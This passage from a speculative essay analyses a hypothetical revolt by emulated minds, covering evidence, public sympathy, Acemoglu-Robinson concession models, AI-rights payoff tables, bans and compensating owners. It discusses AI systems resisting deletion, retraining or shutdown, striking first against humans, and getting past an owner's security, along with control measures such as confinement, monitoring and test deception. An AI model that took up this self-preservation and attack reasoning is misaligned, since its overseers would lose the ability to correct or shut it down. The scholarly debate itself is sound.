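The engineers in the story treat each refusal as a defect and remove it, so nobody has to put down a revolt. The public would probably also see the refusals as defects, if it heard about them at all. Employees who worry about Emma tend to leave quietly. Most people's opinions about her depend on their politics and their hopes of benefiting from her work. Younger people are more willing to believe she is conscious, but they have little influence.

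Emma's own testimony might not help her. Bradley and Saad point out that the firm has a reason to keep her from appearing to suffer, which it could do without preventing her suffering. They suggest that it could train her to say she is happy filing taxes. That would require engineers to reshape a mind in detail, which Hanson doubts they could do. But even if the firm couldn't alter her mind, it could interview fifty copies of her and publish the most cheerful answer.

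Caplan doubts that the public would sympathize with emulations because he thinks human empathy exists mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, and that this is why people feel only mild empathy for other animals. One of his readers, Matt Cederholm, agreed that people would not see emulations as human but thought they would still feel for such human-like beings. The treatment of farm animals supports Caplan, since many people choose cheaper meat even if the animal had a worse life. But emulations, unlike farm animals, could tell people about their lives and ask for legal help, which might win them more sympathy.

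Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give a reason to expect more sympathy for some emulations than for others. People often justify helping their neighbours before distant strangers by pointing to their social ties. By that reasoning, an emulated adviser or assistant might have a stronger claim to their help than a human on the other side of the world. Customers might therefore object if an assistant they had known for years vanished after a strike, but never hear about it if the same thing happened to a thousand copies who checked invoices.

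### Records and relatives

An owner would have reasons not to destroy all the evidence, since logs and states saved during the revolt could help him find out why his workers had rebelled. Such a state would be better evidence than any Jamaican trial record, because an investigator could run it years later and question someone for whom the revolt was still going on.

One employee with access could leak all of this. The owner could claim that a recording was forged, which would be hard to disprove. A leaked saved state would be more convincing, since experts could examine it and talk to her, but anyone who obtained a copy could enslave her. A sympathetic employee might therefore leak only the weaker evidence.

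The law might also require companies to keep records. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests requiring AI systems with legal rights to log how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so that dangerous AIs can be caught. A similar archive for emulations could also show what their owners had done to them, if the regulator was willing to examine it.

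Relatives could be important witnesses. Even if scanning had killed the man an emulation was made from, his widow or daughter might recognise him in it. If she said he had always been stubborn about unfair treatment, the emulation's refusal to work would look less like a software fault. A company that stopped a widow from speaking to her husband's emulation might provoke the kind of anger caused by the attacks on missionaries in Jamaica.

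If people survived scanning, an original could testify that she would have refused the work her emulations were made to do. But she might have signed a confidentiality agreement when she sold her scan, and she might earn money from every copy. A company could also avoid the problem by choosing people without close families, or by making emulations that nobody would recognise. Emma has no single original, because her makers averaged the scans of thousands of volunteers. Starting from this average, she needed millions of years of simulated experience before she could think coherently.

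Campaigners would not have to prove that emulations were conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's would oblige her makers to justify what they do to her, because people would never accept so high a risk of serious harm from a drinks company or an airline. This is a good argument for a court or an ethics committee, but it would probably move fewer voters than a plea from one recognisable person to go home.

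### Concession or crackdown

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model a society in which a rich elite governs and the poor can threaten revolution, especially in a recession, when they have less to lose. The rich can offer them money, but the threat soon passes, and the poor know that the payments may stop when it does. If payments aren't enough to prevent a revolution, the rich have to make a promise that is hard to break, such as extending the vote, which gives the poor a say over future taxes.

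Suppose, with invented figures, that the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, that a revolt would be worth 50 to them, and that the rich can pay at most 20 in any one year. If the poor expect a payment only in the year of the threat, they get 20 for the decade and would do better to revolt. A permanent transfer of 6 a year gives them 60, so they don't revolt.

An owner of emulations would find it even harder to make a believable promise. Once he regained control of the hardware, he could end the threat by pausing everyone. He could then restore his workers from a state saved before the promise, and they would not know he had broken it. Rebels who understood this should settle only for a concession that gave someone other than the owner control of their machines and saved states.

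The owner might prefer to crack down. In *Democratization or Repression*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rulers can respond to a threat of revolution with repression, full democracy or a smaller concession. The smaller concession may look like weakness and lead to bigger demands, so rulers may have to choose between repression and full democracy. Howick had a similar worry about apprenticeship.

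Owners of emulations could repress them easily and would lose a great deal under full democracy. In an earlier version of their theory, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) conclude that the elite lose more from democracy when inequality is higher, so a highly unequal society may end up with a repressive regime. Copying would add to the owners' losses. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could soon form a huge majority, and that equal votes would then give them control of taxes and property law. Whoever could afford the most copies might win every election. As one remedy, Shulman and Bostrom consider making anyone who copies herself share her vote with the copies.

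The theory is about rulers who would bear the loss from a concession themselves. It fits owners better than a parliament of outsiders, who might readily give away the owners' property if they were afraid.

But a failed revolt by emulations might not keep outsiders afraid for long. The survivors of Jamaica's revolt remembered it, and Britain had to assume they might try again. An owner of emulations could find out how the rebels got past his security and fix the weakness, while the workers restored from earlier copies would have learned nothing from the revolt. Outsiders would have reason to worry only if they doubted the fix would hold, or if other owners had not made it.

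### Rights that make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that people who fear advanced AI should give certain rights to AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the state will help the owner if the system resists. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and so do humans. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with made-up payoffs.

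| What the AIs do | What humans do | AIs get | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Leave the AIs alone | 5,000 | 0 |
| Leave humans alone | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Leave humans alone | Leave the AIs alone | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

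A law that only protected AIs from the worst treatment, such as deletion, might not keep the peace. In one version of the model, humans go on exploiting the AIs but treat them a little better. Humans get 3,500, and the AIs get 1,500 if they obey, which is enough to keep the peace because they would get only 1,000 from a war. But the AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. The two payoffs must therefore total more than 4,000, so the arrangement would fail if the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs would also expect humans to take back the protection once it became inconvenient.

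Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A single contract not to attack would be useless, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small trades, and both sides gain from each one. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack. This assumes that later gains are worth as much as immediate ones. The two sides could also still fight if each expected the other to attack.

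Their argument gives people who own no AIs a reason to overrule those who do. The owner benefits from shutting down or retraining a troublesome system, while everyone else shares the risk that it will fight back. British taxpayers were in a similar position when they paid for the soldiers who protected the planters.

How well this applies to emulated people depends mainly on how dangerous they are. Salib and Goldstein think rights reduce the risk only from systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating humans but could not do it easily. If humans can reliably control a system, there is little risk to reduce. A revolt that the owner ended in a second would suggest that humans can reliably control emulations, which would weaken the safety case for freeing them. A revolt that nearly succeeded would strengthen that case but might also provoke an attack, since a side that expects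 its rival to grow stronger has a reason to strike early.

Emulated people would be easier to bargain with than the AIs in the model, because they would want familiar things such as pay, rest and time with their families. But the model treats all AIs as one player, while emulations of different people could disagree about whether to fight or trade. Peace also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein hope that AIs short of computer chips would pay humans to do some work, freeing the chips for other tasks. The retired humans in Hanson's economy would mainly sell things they own, and Salib and Goldstein think such trade keeps the peace only until those things have been sold.

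The rights on offer would also fall well short of what most people mean by freedom. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce without oversight, to improve themselves or to have full privacy, and they take no firm position on votes. They say that denying privacy may do little harm to an AI that doesn't value it for its own sake, but an emulated person would value it. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper about superintelligent AI, comes closer to what an emulation would need. It would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing it needs to exist. For an emulation, that would mean owning her saved states and a machine to run on. Without those, the right to sign a contract would be of little use, because her owner could delete her before she got to court.

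### A ban instead of freedom

A frightened public might want no emulations at all. In Emma's story, governments respond to a series of AI disasters in the 2030s by banning more advanced systems. Bradley and Saad themselves suggest a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI and emulation until there is a plan for making these minds safe and treating them well. They admit this may be unrealistic and also propose narrower bans, legal protections and taxes on mistreatment.

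A moratorium would resemble the abolition of the slave trade, since it would limit the number of future victims but not free the existing ones. A harsher ban might require owners to switch off the emulations they already had, which would end their slavery without freeing them.

Some people would oppose rights for emulations because they wanted to keep the power to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that some experts fear AI rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system, but answers that AIs may cooperate less if humans can delete them at will. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests temporary shutdown as a compromise, since an AI can go offline for a time without permanent harm. This would work for an emulated person if the pause lasted an hour, but after ten years she would return to children who had grown up without her. A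 pause with no end date might be little better than death.

A revolt would make it harder to combine safety with decent treatment. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual ways of making a system like Emma safe would wrong her, because they involve confining her, watching her constantly, deceiving her about whether she is in a test, and changing her beliefs. They think it would be very difficult, though not impossible, to make her safe without such wrongs. A revolt would give the public both evidence that she hated this treatment and a reason to demand more of it. Virginia's legislature treated Nat Turner's revolt as both.

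Humans might also fear what emulations would do once free. Shulman and Bostrom warn that fast-growing numbers of digital minds could use up the money for a universal basic income, and that an equal payment to everyone could fall below what a human needs to live. British voters did not have this worry about people in Jamaica. If outsiders feel only fear, a crackdown or a ban therefore seems more likely than freedom. Freedom would be more likely if a movement for emulated people's rights already existed when the revolt began.

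### What unreliable workers would be worth

Leon-Ablan argues that slave owners hit by revolts wanted compensation because they had no better way out. An owner of emulations would have one because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, he could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. Salib and Goldstein expect AI companies to do this even without a revolt, since a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 per cent.

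A revolt could still destroy the value of a whole line of copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten firms have each spent $100 million training a different emulated person, and that every copy of one of these people rebels. The firm that owns those copies loses its investment and might welcome compensation. The other nine firms can take over its customers, so they have more reason than before to oppose abolition. Owners as a group would want to give up only if copies of many different people rebelled and buyers concluded that no emulated human was reliable.

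Owners might also accept abolition if other kinds of AI could do the same work without complaint. São Paulo's planters found it easier to give up slavery when they could hire immigrants. But emulations freed for this reason would have trouble earning enough to pay for their hardware.

Compensating owners for freed emulations could be cheap. Britain's grant to slave owners was about £25 for each enslaved person. Bradley and Saad expect an emulation to take far more computing to develop than to run, so a government might base its offer on the cost of training the emulation, divided among its copies. If training cost $100 million and there were a million copies, owners would get $100 for each. Owners would also ask for their lost profits, which could be much larger. The government would also have to find computers to run the million freed emulations, because the owners would presumably keep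 theirs.
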